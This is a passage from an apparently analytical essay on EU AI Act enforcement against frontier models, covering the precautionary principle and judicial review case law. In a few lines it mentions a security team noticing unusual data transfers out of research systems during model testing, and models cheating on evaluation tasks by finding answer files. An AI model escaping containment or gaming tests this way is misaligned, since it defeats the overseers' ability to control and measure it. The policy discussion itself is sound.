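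The AI Office probably has less experience than UK AISI. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it has tracked AI's hacking abilities since 2023 and has built harder tests as models improved. The AI Office has had less time, and in July 2025 the Code's lead drafters thought it had too few staff. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help covering all four compulsory risks. It can also appoint independent experts for particular evaluations. It does not seem to have published the results of any evaluation of its own.

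Experience would not remove every problem. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team discovered the July incident when it noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems. If the AI Office tests models with their safeguards off, it will need people who can contain a model as well as people who can evaluate it.

The AI Office also cannot search a provider's records as well as the provider can. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and missed one. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The AI Office would have to rely on the provider for most of this work and check samples of it.

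The AI Office could still be effective if it chose its tests carefully. Repeating a provider's whole assessment would take a large team, but the finding in the worked example depends on one score from 100 tasks. A few good engineers with employee-level access could probably check that score in weeks. In disputes about margins, the AI Office has an advantage over providers because it receives every signatory's Model Report and can see what margin each company allows for similar tests. More engineers would help much less in a dispute about where the tier should begin, because that requires the Commission to say how much risk it considers acceptable.

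## Acting on incomplete evidence under the precautionary principle

The Commission may sometimes have to decide what to do about a model before more testing can settle how dangerous it is. The precautionary principle in EU law lets authorities act against a risk before science has fully established it. The Commission would probably rely on this principle to justify acting on a concern it could not prove, and a provider would reply that the principle does not allow action on a guess. Both could find support in the case law, nearly all of which concerns medicines, food, farm chemicals and the environment.

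### From the Treaty to the 2000 communication

*The ‘Antechamber’ of Emergencies* (Ferri, 2025) traces the precautionary principle mainly to international environmental law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes precaution one of the principles behind EU environmental policy, but the Treaty does not define it.

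The EU courts then extended the precautionary principle to health. In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the Court of Justice upheld a ban on exporting British beef during the mad cow disease crisis, although scientists had not proved that the disease could pass to people. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance, now the General Court, reasoned that environmental policy exists partly to protect human health, and that the Treaty requires other policies to take account of both environmental and health protection. The principle therefore also applies when the EU protects health through other policies, such as farm policy.

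In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about slimming drugs, the same court called precaution a general principle of law that covers public health, safety and the environment. Ferri agrees that it has become a general principle but finds that its nature, scope and application remain uncertain.

The Commission set out its own approach in a February 2000 communication. Precaution applies when a scientific evaluation leaves a risk uncertain but gives reasonable grounds to fear effects that would breach the EU's chosen level of protection. Any measure should be proportionate, treat similar cases alike, consider the benefits and drawbacks of acting and not acting, and stay open to review as new evidence arrives.

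Under the communication, a company must show that its product is safe if the product needs approval before sale, as medicines and pesticides do. For other products, the authorities may shift the burden of proof to the producer in a particular case, but not as a general rule. AI models need no approval before release, so the communication gives the Commission no general right to presume that a model is dangerous until the provider proves otherwise.

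In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance treated the communication's account of risk assessment as a statement of existing law. On that account, a public authority has two tasks:

- It obtains a scientific assessment of how likely the harm is and how serious it would be. Independent experts should do this work.
- It decides what level of risk is unacceptable for society. This is a political choice, and it may depend on how severe, lasting or reversible the harm would be.

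Officials usually call the scientific task risk assessment and the political one risk management, although the court put both under the first name.

*Alpharma* leaves it to public institutions to set the acceptable level of risk, which supports the view that the Commission may decide for itself whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The case law gives companies no comparable right to choose how much danger the public should bear. But the Council and the Commission were applying a directive that expressly let them withdraw an additive on serious health grounds. The AI Act does not say as clearly that the Commission may set the acceptable level, so *Alpharma* does not settle the matter.

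### Two antibiotics in animal feed

The leading cases concern antibiotics that farmers gave to healthy animals in low doses to speed their growth. Since the 1970s, scientists had warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass the resistance on to people, which would make some medicines useless. Nobody had proved such a link when the Council banned four of these antibiotics in December 1998, according to the court's press release (Times Higher Education, *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, 2002). Pfizer was the only producer of one of them, virginiamycin, and Alpharma was Europe's largest supplier of another, bacitracin zinc. Both companies sued, and both lost in September 2002.

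The evidence against virginiamycin was disputed. Denmark had banned it in January 1998 and sent its data to the Commission, which asked the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition for an opinion. The committee concluded that the additive posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It shared the general worry about resistance, but thought it could not make a full assessment without figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people.

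The committee also criticised Denmark's laboratory work. One test had used a strain of bacteria that was particularly good at exchanging genes, which the committee considered artificial. It thought the result showed, at best, the highest rate at which resistance might spread. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence of transfer. According to Segnana (2002), in *The Precautionary Principle*, the committee replied only that the study contained no new information.

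The Council imposed the ban anyway, and in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) the Court of First Instance upheld it. The institutions had to show that they had made as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, and that it gave them enough information to conclude, on an objective scientific basis, that the additive posed a risk. They did not have to prove that the danger was real or how serious it was.

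The court also held that an authority may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning one based on scientifically unverified conjecture. The available data must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not prove it. An authority also may not aim for zero risk, because nobody can prove that a product will never cause harm.

The Council had also departed from its own experts' conclusion. The Court of First Instance held that it could, because scientific authority alone does not justify the exercise of public power and the expert committee had no political responsibility. But an institution that rejects an expert opinion must explain why. In the English text that Segnana quotes, the scientific level of its reasons must be "at least commensurate" with that of the opinion. The institution can rely on a further opinion, on other evidence of at least equal weight, or on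 parts of the experts' reasoning.

The Council mostly did the last of these. The committee had doubted that resistance passed to people but had not excluded it, and the court found that the Council had drawn a different conclusion from largely the same data. Segnana adds that the court identified three scientific studies that supported the link. Those studies matter because "the experts did not exclude it" would be a very weak test on its own, since experts can rarely exclude anything completely.

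Under the AI Act, the Commission would have to examine a provider's Model Report carefully and impartially, but it would not have to answer the report as it would an expert opinion, because the provider is not independent. The scientific panel is much more like the committee. If the panel advised that a model gave novices little help with a dangerous procedure, the Commission could disagree, but it could not just cite precaution in general terms. It would have to explain at a comparable technical level why, for example, the panel had read too much into a small uplift study.

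A provider could also make the same criticism that the committee made of the Danish test. If the AI Office's engineers built unusually good tools for a model, the score they obtained might show only the most that any attacker could achieve. *Pfizer* suggests that the AI Office could still use such a score, but would be unwise to rely on it alone.

There was even less evidence on bacitracin zinc, because the EU's committee had given no opinion on it. The Court of First Instance held that institutions may ban an additive without such an opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. It accepted that both conditions were met, since the institutions had opinions on related antibiotics and reports from bodies such as the World Health Organization. Available research also suggested that resistance was especially likely to spread within this class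 of drugs.

The Commission could likewise use results from one AI model to interpret results from a similar one, but it would still have to evaluate the second model before requesting better safeguards.

### Pesticides and aloe drinks

In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoid insecticides to protect bees. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found high risks from some uses and gaps in the data on others. The restrictions also covered spraying on leaves, which EFSA had not yet assessed. The Commission reasoned that the risk would be similar, because these chemicals spread through the whole plant however farmers apply them.

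The General Court ruled against Bayer in 2018 in a judgment that also explained who bears the burden of proof when the Commission reviews an approval. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021) and confirmed that the precautionary principle does not require an exhaustive risk assessment before an authority acts. If it did, an authority could never act while the science was uncertain.

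The inference about spraying was fairly safe because biologists understood how the chemicals move through a plant. Inferences about AI models are usually weaker. A model that is good at troubleshooting one laboratory procedure may be poor at another, and nobody can yet reliably predict this from how the model works. The AI Office would therefore have a greater need to test each important ability directly.

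In *Blaise* (2019), French activists were prosecuted for damaging containers of weedkiller that contained glyphosate. They argued that the EU's pesticide rules breached the precautionary principle, partly because the company applying for approval provides the safety studies. The Court of Justice upheld the rules. It accepted that applicants must prove safety and supply the studies, as long as the authorities assess those studies independently. The authorities must consider the most reliable and recent research, and must not automatically give the applicant's studies the most weight.

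EU law therefore has no general rule against letting AI providers run the first tests. But *Blaise* weighs against the view that the AI Office should accept a provider's results whenever its process was sound. The Court upheld the pesticide rules because a public authority scrutinises the company's studies before anyone may sell the product. An AI provider can release its model before any such scrutiny, which makes independent checks afterwards more important.

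Precaution can also require an authority to be stricter. In *Sweden v Commission* (2007), the General Court annulled the approval of the weedkiller paraquat. A field study had found exposure above the EU's acceptable limit for people who spray it. The court held that solid evidence that reasonably raises doubts about a substance's safety is, in principle, enough to refuse approval.

Such challenges are hard to win unless the authority has ignored a clear limit. According to Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024), the General Court rejected a claim by the campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe that renewing the approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide, breached the precautionary principle. The Commission has not published any limit on acceptable systemic risk, so a member state that thought the Commission too lenient towards an AI provider would have little to measure the decision against.

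The Commission lost the most recent of the leading cases. Aloe leaves contain hydroxyanthracene derivatives, which have a laxative effect. In 2017 EFSA concluded that these should be treated as able to damage DNA and cause cancer unless specific data showed otherwise, although uncertainty remained. It could not recommend a safe daily intake. In 2021 the Commission banned from food all aloe leaf preparations containing any amount of these substances.

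A company that sold drinks made from the leaf's inner gel challenged the ban, and the General Court annulled it in *Aloe Vera of Europe v Commission* (2024). The court found that the Commission seemed to have assumed that no amount was safe because it lacked data on a safe amount. The food regulation did not allow this, since a ban required an identified harmful effect and either an intake far above that of a normal diet or some other potential risk to consumers. For substances whose harm was possible but uncertain, the regulation offered the milder option of placing them under EU scrutiny.

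The General Court accepted that food businesses can be required to prove that their products are safe, but only if adding a substance may lead people to consume much more of it than they would in a normal diet. Without data on normal intakes, a business could not make that comparison. An AI provider would have a similar complaint if the Commission demanded proof that its model gave novices no more than an acceptable amount of help, but had never said what it would compare that help with.

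The court decided related challenges to the same regulation that day. It annulled provisions in cases T-271/21 and T-274/21, according to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls certain restrictions imposed by European Commission on hydroxyanthracene derivatives*, and reached a similar result in T-302/21, according to Food Compliance International's *CJEU overturns EU-wide ban on the presence of hydroxyanthracene derivatives* (2024). The Commission does not seem to have appealed.

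In *Aloe Vera of Europe*, the company first relied on the precautionary principle but later told the court that a ruling on the principle as such was unnecessary. The court decided the case on the wording of the food regulation. The ruling shows that precaution cannot replace the conditions that a particular law sets for a particular measure, but it does not narrow what precaution allows in general.

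### Whether the principle applies to Article 55

The AI Act does not seem to mention the precautionary principle, whereas the EU's main regulations on chemicals and pesticides state that it underpins their provisions. A provider could therefore argue that the legislature deliberately left it out of the AI Act.

This argument probably does not exclude the principle. In *Alpharma*, the Court of First Instance noted that neither the Treaty nor the feed legislation defined the precautionary principle, but still interpreted that legislation in light of it. The AI Act also aims at a high level of protection for health and safety. Article 55 covers "possible" systemic risks, and the definition of systemic risk includes harm that is reasonably foreseeable but has not happened. A duty to address such risks would make little sense if everyone had to wait for proof before acting.

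The precautionary principle fits some systemic risks better than others. A pandemic started with a model's help would threaten public health, which the principle clearly covers. Loss of control and cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids would at least threaten safety. The case for applying the principle to harmful manipulation is much weaker, because the courts developed it to protect people's bodies and surroundings, and a precautionary limit on persuasion could restrict freedom of expression.

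Biological misuse also differs from the decided cases because someone would have to cause the harm deliberately, whereas antibiotic resistance could spread without anyone intending harm. But the court defined risk by the chance that using a product would harm a protected interest, and deliberate misuse is one kind of use. The difference mainly affects the evidence, because the Commission would have to consider how many people might attempt misuse and what else they would need to succeed.

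If the principle applies, it would guide how the Commission and the courts read the AI Act without giving the Commission new powers. A "serious and substantiated concern" is already a precautionary threshold, since it allows action before proof. The principle supports the view that a concern can be substantiated even when the size of the risk is uncertain. After the aloe case, the Commission could hardly use the principle to skip the evaluation that Article 93(1)(b) requires. The principle also would not make it easier to prove an infringement for a fine, because a fine punishes past conduct and does not in itself protect anyone from a future risk.

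In recital (g) of the European Commission's text of the Code, signatories recognise the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly where the lack or quality of scientific data "does not yet permit a complete assessment". The recital draws one practical conclusion from this, that signatories should consider current trends in the adoption and development of models when they identify systemic risks.

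That conclusion is narrower than the general statement before it, because it concerns which risks a provider puts on its list, not how much remaining risk it may accept. Suppose a provider's models have roughly doubled their score on a set of laboratory tasks with each release. Under recital (g), the provider should not leave a biological risk off its list merely because the current model falls slightly short of being dangerous. The recital does not specify how large the safety margin should be or who wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

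The recital also binds nobody directly, because recitals explain the Code's commitments without adding to them. But signatories have agreed that the commitments should be read in light of their purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A signatory would therefore struggle to argue that gaps in the data justify a small safety margin. A provider that has not signed the Code could make that argument more easily, although Article 55 would still apply to it.

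The Code's expectation that signatories will often use state-of-the-art methods helps a cautious regulator, because a provider that saves money on testing cannot then defend itself by pointing to the resulting uncertainty. But the Code calls for assessment and mitigation in proportion to the risk, so precaution does not require the most expensive possible test of every remote danger.

### A danger with no past incidents

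The parties in *Pfizer* took opposing positions on uncertainty that would probably reappear in a case about AI. The Council argued that once new scientific evidence pointed to a danger, the institutions could require the producer to prove that its product was still safe. Pfizer replied that precaution does not reverse the burden of proof, and that the authorities had to show that harm was probable. It also argued that society must accept very small risks in return for a product's benefits, because proving that there is no risk is impossible and requiring such proof would soon paralyse innovation.

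There are good reasons to make uncertainty count against an AI provider. The provider built the model and can usually reduce the uncertainty more easily than anyone else. If gaps in the evidence worked in its favour, it would gain by leaving them open. Some mistakes would also be permanent. For instance, a provider that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies. The court gave weight to a similar point in *Pfizer* and, as Segnana notes, called antibiotic resistance "virtually irreversible".

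No provider can prove that its model will never help anyone build a weapon. If every doubt counted against the provider, the Commission could restrict any model as a precaution.

Biological weapons are a hard case for both positions, because no publicly known attack seems to have depended on an AI model's help. That record is weak evidence of safety. If attacks happened at random at a steady rate, three years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. Ruling out rates above one per 1,000 years with the same confidence would take about 3,000 years without an attack. Under *Pfizer* and *Alpharma*, an authority need not wait for the harm to occur.

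The absence of incidents makes the size of the risk very hard to estimate. Suppose that each year 100 people want to start an epidemic and have access to basic laboratory equipment, and that each has a one in a million chance of succeeding without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 in 10,000 each year. If an AI model makes each of them ten times more likely to succeed, that chance rises to about 1 in 1,000.

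An uplift study that tests novices on harmless tasks needing similar skills could give some idea of the tenfold increase. The other two figures are barely more than guesses. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the annual chance with the model could be anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

The court upheld the ban without requiring anyone to show that harm was probable, even though the committee had no figures for how much resistance passed from animals to people. The Commission could therefore probably act on good evidence that a model greatly increases a novice's chances of carrying out an attack, without a reliable figure for the overall risk. Pfizer's position would make it almost impossible to act on such evidence, because nobody could show that an attack was probable.

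The Council's position goes too far in the other direction if a bare possibility is enough to shift the burden. The Court of First Instance distinguished a hazard, which is anything capable of causing harm, from a risk, which also depends on how likely the harm is. A model that can explain a dangerous procedure is a hazard, but whether it poses a risk depends on its safeguards, what else an attacker needs, and how much the explanation adds to what a search engine already provides.

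Applied to biological weapons, that distinction suggests roughly the following:

| Evidence | Would it support precautionary measures? |
|---|---|
| An expert describes how future models might design a new pathogen | No, because it says nothing about this model |
| The model does well in a written virology exam | Probably not by itself, because exam knowledge may not help much in a laboratory |
| Novices with the model complete many more laboratory steps than novices with a search engine | Probably, if the study is sound and the tasks are relevant |
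| Novices make that progress, and testers also get past the model's safeguards in a few hours | Almost certainly |

These answers suggest a sensible division of the burden. The Commission should first show, with tests of the model itself, that there is a plausible route from the model to serious harm. The provider should then bear more of the remaining uncertainty about the size of the risk. It could respond with a better study or with evidence that its safeguards block the route, but not merely by pointing out that no attack has happened.

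Providers sometimes apply a similar rule to themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's own threshold for help with weapons, though it had not confirmed this. A provider with such a policy would find it hard to argue in court that acting before proof is unreasonable. But a company's voluntary caution does not show that the law requires the same caution of its competitors.

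The precautionary principle gives less guidance when either choice could harm people's health. The benefits of antibiotics in feed were mainly faster growth and cheaper meat, so the choice in *Pfizer* was largely between health and money. But a model that could help a terrorist may also help researchers develop a vaccine. The Code encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. Filtering out a few dangerous procedures, or limiting access to them to verified laboratories, would therefore be much easier to justify on uncertain evidence than withdrawing the whole model.

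Any such measure should also be open to revision. According to Segnana, the regulation that banned the antibiotics described the ban as an interim measure that the institutions could reconsider after further research. The Commission could do the same for an AI model by stating what evidence would lead it to lift a restriction, such as a larger uplift study that found no meaningful benefit for novices. The provider would then have a reason to run the study, and the Commission would have to justify keeping the restriction after a reassuring result.

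## The case for judicial restraint

If the Commission restricts a model that the provider still believes is safe enough, the dispute moves to the General Court. The judges must then decide how closely to examine a technical judgment that they could hardly have made themselves. For decades the EU courts have mostly examined such judgments lightly. They have decent reasons for this, but those reasons apply much better to some questions about an AI model than to others.

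### What an action for annulment can achieve

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a provider can ask the court to annul a Commission decision on four grounds: the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed the Treaties or a law made under them, or misused its powers by pursuing a purpose for which they were not granted. A provider might argue, for example, that the Commission misread the AI Act or made a manifest error of assessment, meaning one serious enough to make the decision implausible.

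The court can annul all or part of the decision or dismiss the action, but it cannot replace the decision with its own, except on fines, where it has unlimited jurisdiction. After an annulment, the Commission can decide again as long as it respects the judgment.

*Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 27 October 2022* explains that EU law presumes a decision is lawful until the institution withdraws it or a court removes it. Advocates general advise the Court of Justice before it rules, but the judges do not have to follow them. Because of this presumption, a provider ordered to withdraw its model would normally have to keep it off the market during the case, unless a judge suspended the decision.

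Emiliou also points out that the Treaties list the grounds for annulment but are silent on how intensively the courts should review a decision. The judges have worked that out themselves, and their answer depends on the kind of question:

| Question | Example from a dispute over a model | How closely the court looks |
|---|---|---|
| What does the law mean? | Does "mitigate" in Article 55 require the risk to fall to a particular level? | It decides for itself |
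| What happened? | Did the model solve 12 tasks or 19 in the AI Office's run? | It decides for itself |
| What does complex evidence show? | Would a model with that score give real attackers much help? | It looks for a manifest error |
| Which option should the authority choose? | Is that much help tolerable? | It looks for a manifest error, misuse of powers or a clear excess of discretion, but only if the law left the choice to the authority |

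Even in the last two rows, the court checks whether the Commission's evidence was accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it covered everything relevant, and whether it could support the conclusion. Judges can apply these tests strictly, as they have in some merger cases since *Tetra Laval* (2005). On the restrained view, the court should use them to check the Commission's assessment without redoing it.

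### Why judges hold back

The constitutional argument for restraint is that the Treaties require each EU institution to respect the powers of the others, and the legislature made the Commission the supervisor of these models. Judges who replaced the Commission's assessment with their own would be taking over that role. The Court of Justice repeated in its 2025 judgment on titanium dioxide, a white pigment, that courts must not do this, although the Commission lost the case.

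A more practical argument is that judges lack specialist knowledge. Krajewski, in *On crosswords and jigsaw puzzles*, notes that the EU courts recruit their judges as legal generalists because the courts hear every kind of case. Specialists also have tacit knowledge, which they can't easily put into words for an outsider. An experienced evaluator may sense from transcripts of failed attempts that a model is close to solving a task and would succeed with better tools, while a judge would probably see only the failures.

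Some scholars are more optimistic, arguing that a lawyer can at least tell whether an expert's account is consistent, because scientific reasoning is a refined form of everyday reasoning. Krajewski doubts that this is enough for today's most complex and contested questions, and warns that a long technical passage in a judgment does not prove that the court reviewed the matter thoroughly. The optimists are probably right about crude mistakes, such as a report counting the same task twice. But two conflicting accounts of how well a model would perform with better tools may both be consistent, so a judge could not tell which was right by checking for consistency.

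The judges may also hear rather one-sided scientific evidence. Krajewski cites the argument that most of the scientific information reaching the EU courts comes from the regulated industries, because the rules on who may sue are so restrictive. In an AI case, the provider would bring its own experts and data and the Commission would defend its decision, but independent researchers who thought the Commission had been too lenient would rarely appear before the court.

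Several EU agencies have tried to solve the problem of expertise with boards of appeal, which are independent of the agencies' decision-makers and include lawyers and specialists. Krajewski considers the European Chemicals Agency's board one of the most successful. The AI Act sets up no such board for the Commission's decisions on models, so a provider's technical complaint would go straight to the generalist judges of the EU courts.

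The other common argument for restraint is speed. Scholars whom Krajewski cites fear that strict review makes authorities less willing to take precautions. Some of them, writing about countries outside the EU, want courts to return to deference so that regulators can act before it is too late. EU litigation is slow. The banking dispute described below began with an application on 5 May 2015 and ended with a judgment on 4 May 2023, and a provider would replace its model many times over such a period.

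This argument is weaker once the Commission has acted, because its decision takes effect during the court case and delay in court mainly hurts the provider. The danger to the public comes earlier, if officials spend an extra year gathering evidence because they expect hostile judges. It is hard to measure how often that happens.

### Technical and political discretion

Lawyers use "discretion" for two kinds of decision, and courts have a different reason for restraint with each. An authority exercises technical discretion when it judges what the evidence shows and competent people could disagree. It exercises political discretion when it chooses between interests, such as safety and access to a useful product. A doctorate in virology might equip a judge to review the technical judgment, but it would not strengthen the judge's claim to make the political choice.

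Technical discretion covers less than authorities sometimes suggest. Emiliou argues that an assessment is "complex" only if reasonable, well-informed people could disagree about the result. It is not enough that establishing the facts takes time and special knowledge. Complicated facts, Emiliou adds, give judges "no excuse for inertia or superficiality". A reader quotes this passage in a comment below *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023), a post by the competition lawyer Pablo Ibáñez Colomo on the blog Chillin'Competition.

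On that definition, whether a model cheated on 4 of the 19 tasks the AI Office counted as solved would often be an ordinary question of fact. The logs are long, and the judges may need an expert to explain them, but they usually show whether the model found the answer file. How well a criminal group could reproduce the AI Office's tools is a complex question, because the answer depends on assumptions about people nobody has observed.

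The two kinds of discretion are hard to separate in practice. Krajewski explains that experts have to decide how much evidence of a hazard is enough, and that this decision involves a value judgment. The more cautious the experts are, the more their decision protects the public rather than the industry. An AI evaluator who recommends a safety margin of ten points instead of five may be making a statistical point, expressing a dislike of risk, or both. The margin will look technical in the decision either way, so a court that deferred to every number in the Commission's reasoning would sometimes defer to a policy choice without noticing.

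### A microscope in Munich

The classic statement of the obligations that come with an authority's discretion arose from a customs dispute. Between 1979 and 1981 the Technical University of Munich imported a Japanese electron microscope for research in chemistry, biology and geology. Scientific instruments were duty-free only if nobody in the European Community made one of equivalent scientific value. The customs office first let the microscope in without charge but later demanded 31,110 marks in duty, plus tax. In 1983 the Commission ruled that a Philips microscope was equivalent.

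The German Federal Finance Court doubted that judges should continue to review such cases only for manifest errors, and asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's decision was valid. In *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991), the Court preserved the Commission's discretion on technical questions but attached conditions. The Commission must carefully and impartially examine everything relevant to the individual case, let the person concerned make their case, and give adequate reasons. The Court explained that without these safeguards it could not check whether the facts and law on which the discretion depended were present.

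The Commission had failed on every count. It admitted that it always followed its group of experts because it had no other source of information about the instruments. But nothing showed that the group knew the relevant sciences or had consulted anyone who did. The university had no chance to address the experts, and the Commission had copied its reasons from an earlier decision. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid without deciding which microscope was better.

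The AI Office could make similar mistakes. It might have software engineers run a biological evaluation without anyone who has worked in a virology laboratory, or the Commission might reuse its reasoning about one company's model in a decision about another's. A provider could win on either point even if the judges knew nothing about biology.

The judgment also comes closest of these cases to respecting a private party's expertise. The Court of Justice observed that the importing institution, a university, knew best which technical characteristics it needed for its work, and held that the comparison had to use the information it supplied about its research. A provider could make the same claim about how its model works. But the university gained only a right to have its knowledge taken into account, and the Commission could still disagree after hearing it.

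### The savings accounts of Crédit Lyonnais

The strongest recent support for restraint is *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023), a dispute about a risk that everyone agreed was low. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the larger euro-area banks, applies a leverage ratio that compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. French banks must transfer part of the deposits in certain regulated savings accounts to a public institution, the Caisse des dépôts. By law, supervisors "may permit" a bank to exclude these sums from the calculation. The ECB let the rest of the Crédit agricole group exclude all of them but let Crédit Lyonnais exclude only 66%.

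The ECB was worried because savers could withdraw their money at once, while the Caisse could take up to ten days to repay the bank. In recent crises, banks had lost 10% to 30% of their deposits in under five days. For Crédit Lyonnais, a 30% withdrawal meant €5.4 billion, and it might have to sell assets quickly at a loss to raise that much.

The bank answered that the French state guaranteed the accounts and that savers had tended to put money into them during past crises. The General Court found this persuasive. It also thought the ECB's example involved a different kind of deposit, and it annulled the part of the decision concerning the remaining 34%.

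The Court of Justice overturned that judgment. The General Court had weighed the same factors differently from the ECB and replaced the ECB's view of the risk with its own. It had not found the ECB's facts wrong or incomplete, or shown that the ECB's view was manifestly incorrect.

The Court of Justice then decided the case itself, and its reasoning would greatly help the Commission in a dispute over AI. It held that an authority assessing future risks must use scenarios that are "not implausible", but need not prove that events with the same characteristics have happened before. The bank's evidence about past crises did not show that a sudden withdrawal was "wholly implausible". The Court also left it to the ECB to decide whether even a low risk of the French state defaulting should count.

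A dispute over a frontier model would resemble the one over savings accounts in *Crédit Lyonnais*. The provider would say that no attack has ever depended on a model like this one, and the Commission would describe how one could. If the courts followed that judgment, the provider would have to show that the scenario was implausible, which is much harder than showing that it was unlikely.

### The blocked merger of Three and O2

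In May 2016 the Commission blocked the mobile operator Three from buying its British competitor O2. The General Court annulled the decision in 2020, partly because the Commission had not shown a "strong probability" of significant harm to competition. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in July 2023 and sent the case back. According to the Court's press release, *Commission v CK Telecoms UK Investments* (2023), a particularly high standard of proof cannot apply to an analysis of the future.

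A court can undermine a regulator's discretion through the standard of proof as easily as through the standard of review. If judges said they would defer to the Commission's technical judgment but required near certainty that a model was dangerous, the Commission would lose almost every AI case.

The General Court had also erred by failing to ask, after it found fault with several parts of the decision, whether the factors and findings as a whole still showed significant harm. An AI provider that discredited one of the Commission's four evaluations would therefore not automatically win.

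In *CK Telecoms*, however, the Court of Justice held that the EU courts may themselves interpret the concepts used in merger analysis, including those, such as "close competitors", that cannot be applied without economics. As Chillin'Competition explains, the Commission has a margin of discretion when it applies the rules to economic facts, but not when it interprets them. The Court did not adopt the approach proposed by Advocate General Kokott, which, on Ibáñez Colomo's reading, would have confined review of merger decisions to manifest errors.

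### Whether the AI Act gives the Commission this margin

The Commission would cite *Crédit Lyonnais* to argue that the supervisor chooses what risk is acceptable. A provider would cite the part of *CK Telecoms* about interpretation to argue that Article 55 imposes a legal duty, that the Commission merely enforces it, and that the courts decide what it requires.

The provider can point to differences from the banking case. Crédit Lyonnais wanted an exemption from a general rule. It met all three conditions, but the law still said only that the supervisor "may" grant the exemption, so the ECB plainly had a choice. A provider needs no permission to release its model. Article 93 of the AI Act also says "may", but there the word lets the Commission decide only whether to use a power once the conditions exist, not what the conditions mean.

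The banking rule has since moved towards the AI Act's approach. Since June 2021 banks have been able to leave these sums out without asking permission, and the Court of Justice described the change as transferring to banks the responsibility for assessing whether that is justified. The new rule came too late to apply to Crédit Lyonnais, so the Court did not have to consider how much discretion a supervisor has when the law leaves the first assessment to the company, which is the question an AI provider would raise.

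The Commission also has arguments for being left a margin of judgment. Article 93 uses the phrases "necessary and appropriate" and "serious and substantiated concern", and legislatures tend to use such phrases when they expect an authority to exercise judgment. Under Article 55(2), alternative means of compliance go to the Commission "for assessment". The strongest argument is that the provider's duty sets no numerical limit on risk, so a court that refused the Commission any margin would have to choose a level of risk itself.

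The courts would most likely define "mitigate" and "serious and substantiated concern" without deference, but give the Commission some leeway in judging whether the evidence about a particular model meets those definitions and in choosing whether and how to respond.

The outcome would depend almost entirely on how the court defines the duty in Article 55. The judges might hold that a provider must reduce risk to a level that it can justify with state-of-the-art methods. If the Commission then recalled a well-justified model because it preferred less risk, it would have misread the law, and the court could annul the decision without reviewing any test reports. If the judges instead held that Article 55 requires sufficient protection of the public and lets the Commission decide what is sufficient, the same recall would probably survive on the same evidence.

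A third possibility is that the courts insist on defining the law but produce a definition too vague to decide anything. Ibáñez Colomo argues in the abstract of *Judicial review in EU merger control towards deference on issues of law?* that when a court can work out what a concept means only after a complex assessment, its review may in practice become deferential and turn to process instead of substance. *CK Telecoms* left the question of how close "close" competitors are to be settled case by case. Acceptable systemic risk seems even more exposed to this problem, because economists at least have standard ways of measuring how readily customers switch between two phone companies.

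Restraint would then mean more deference than its defenders usually argue for. They can justify letting the Commission judge evidence that it understands better than the courts do. It is harder to justify letting the Commission decide what the duty it enforces means, particularly if, as Palumbo argues, the legislature should have made the main political choices itself.

### What is left of the provider's expertise

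The EU courts defer to the body the law makes responsible for the decision, which in an annulment action is the Commission. They do not separately defer to the provider's experts, even if those experts know the most about its model.

For the model that scored 52% against a risk tier of 60%, the provider considers a safety margin of five points sufficient and the Commission insists on ten. If competent evaluators could defend either figure, the Commission has made no manifest error, so its choice stands and the provider loses. A judge who privately thought it 70% likely that five points were enough would still have to dismiss the action. If the AI Office had accepted five points, that decision would have stood too, because a court would hardly call it manifestly wrong.

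Light review by the courts does not secure the AI Office's deference to a provider's sound reasoning, because it also protects an AI Office that refuses to defer. To get that deference, the provider would have to argue that the AI Act itself forbids the Commission to reject a finding without identifying a flaw in it. The judges would examine that point of law in full, and the argument may well help the provider more than another uplift study would.

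The procedural rights from the Munich case also still have some value. The Commission has to hear the provider and give reasons that a court can follow, and a court can annul the decision if the Commission's experts lack the right knowledge. A provider that wins in court may get only a new decision, but that decision can be much better for it. The ECB refused Crédit agricole's first request outright in 2016. After the General Court annulled that refusal in 2018, the ECB gave most of the group everything it had asked for and gave Crédit Lyonnais two thirds.

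The EU courts generally judge a decision by the facts and the law as they stood when the Commission adopted it. An experiment that a provider holds back until trial may therefore count for little, so the provider should present its strongest technical case to the AI Office, even if it expects the AI Office to disagree.

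## The case for close judicial scrutiny

A court that reviews only for manifest errors can still examine the evidence closely. The Commission has lost cases because judges found its evidence unconvincing or incomplete. In one of them, it had relied on a committee of specialists with much more experience than the AI Office has.

### Tetra Laval and the evidence for a prediction

The test comes from a merger case about drinks packaging. Tetra Laval dominated the market for aseptic (sterile) cartons and wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal. It predicted that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to win customers for its bottle machines, for example through tied sales or loyalty rebates, and would dominate that market too by 2005. The Court of First Instance annulled the decision, and the Commission appealed.

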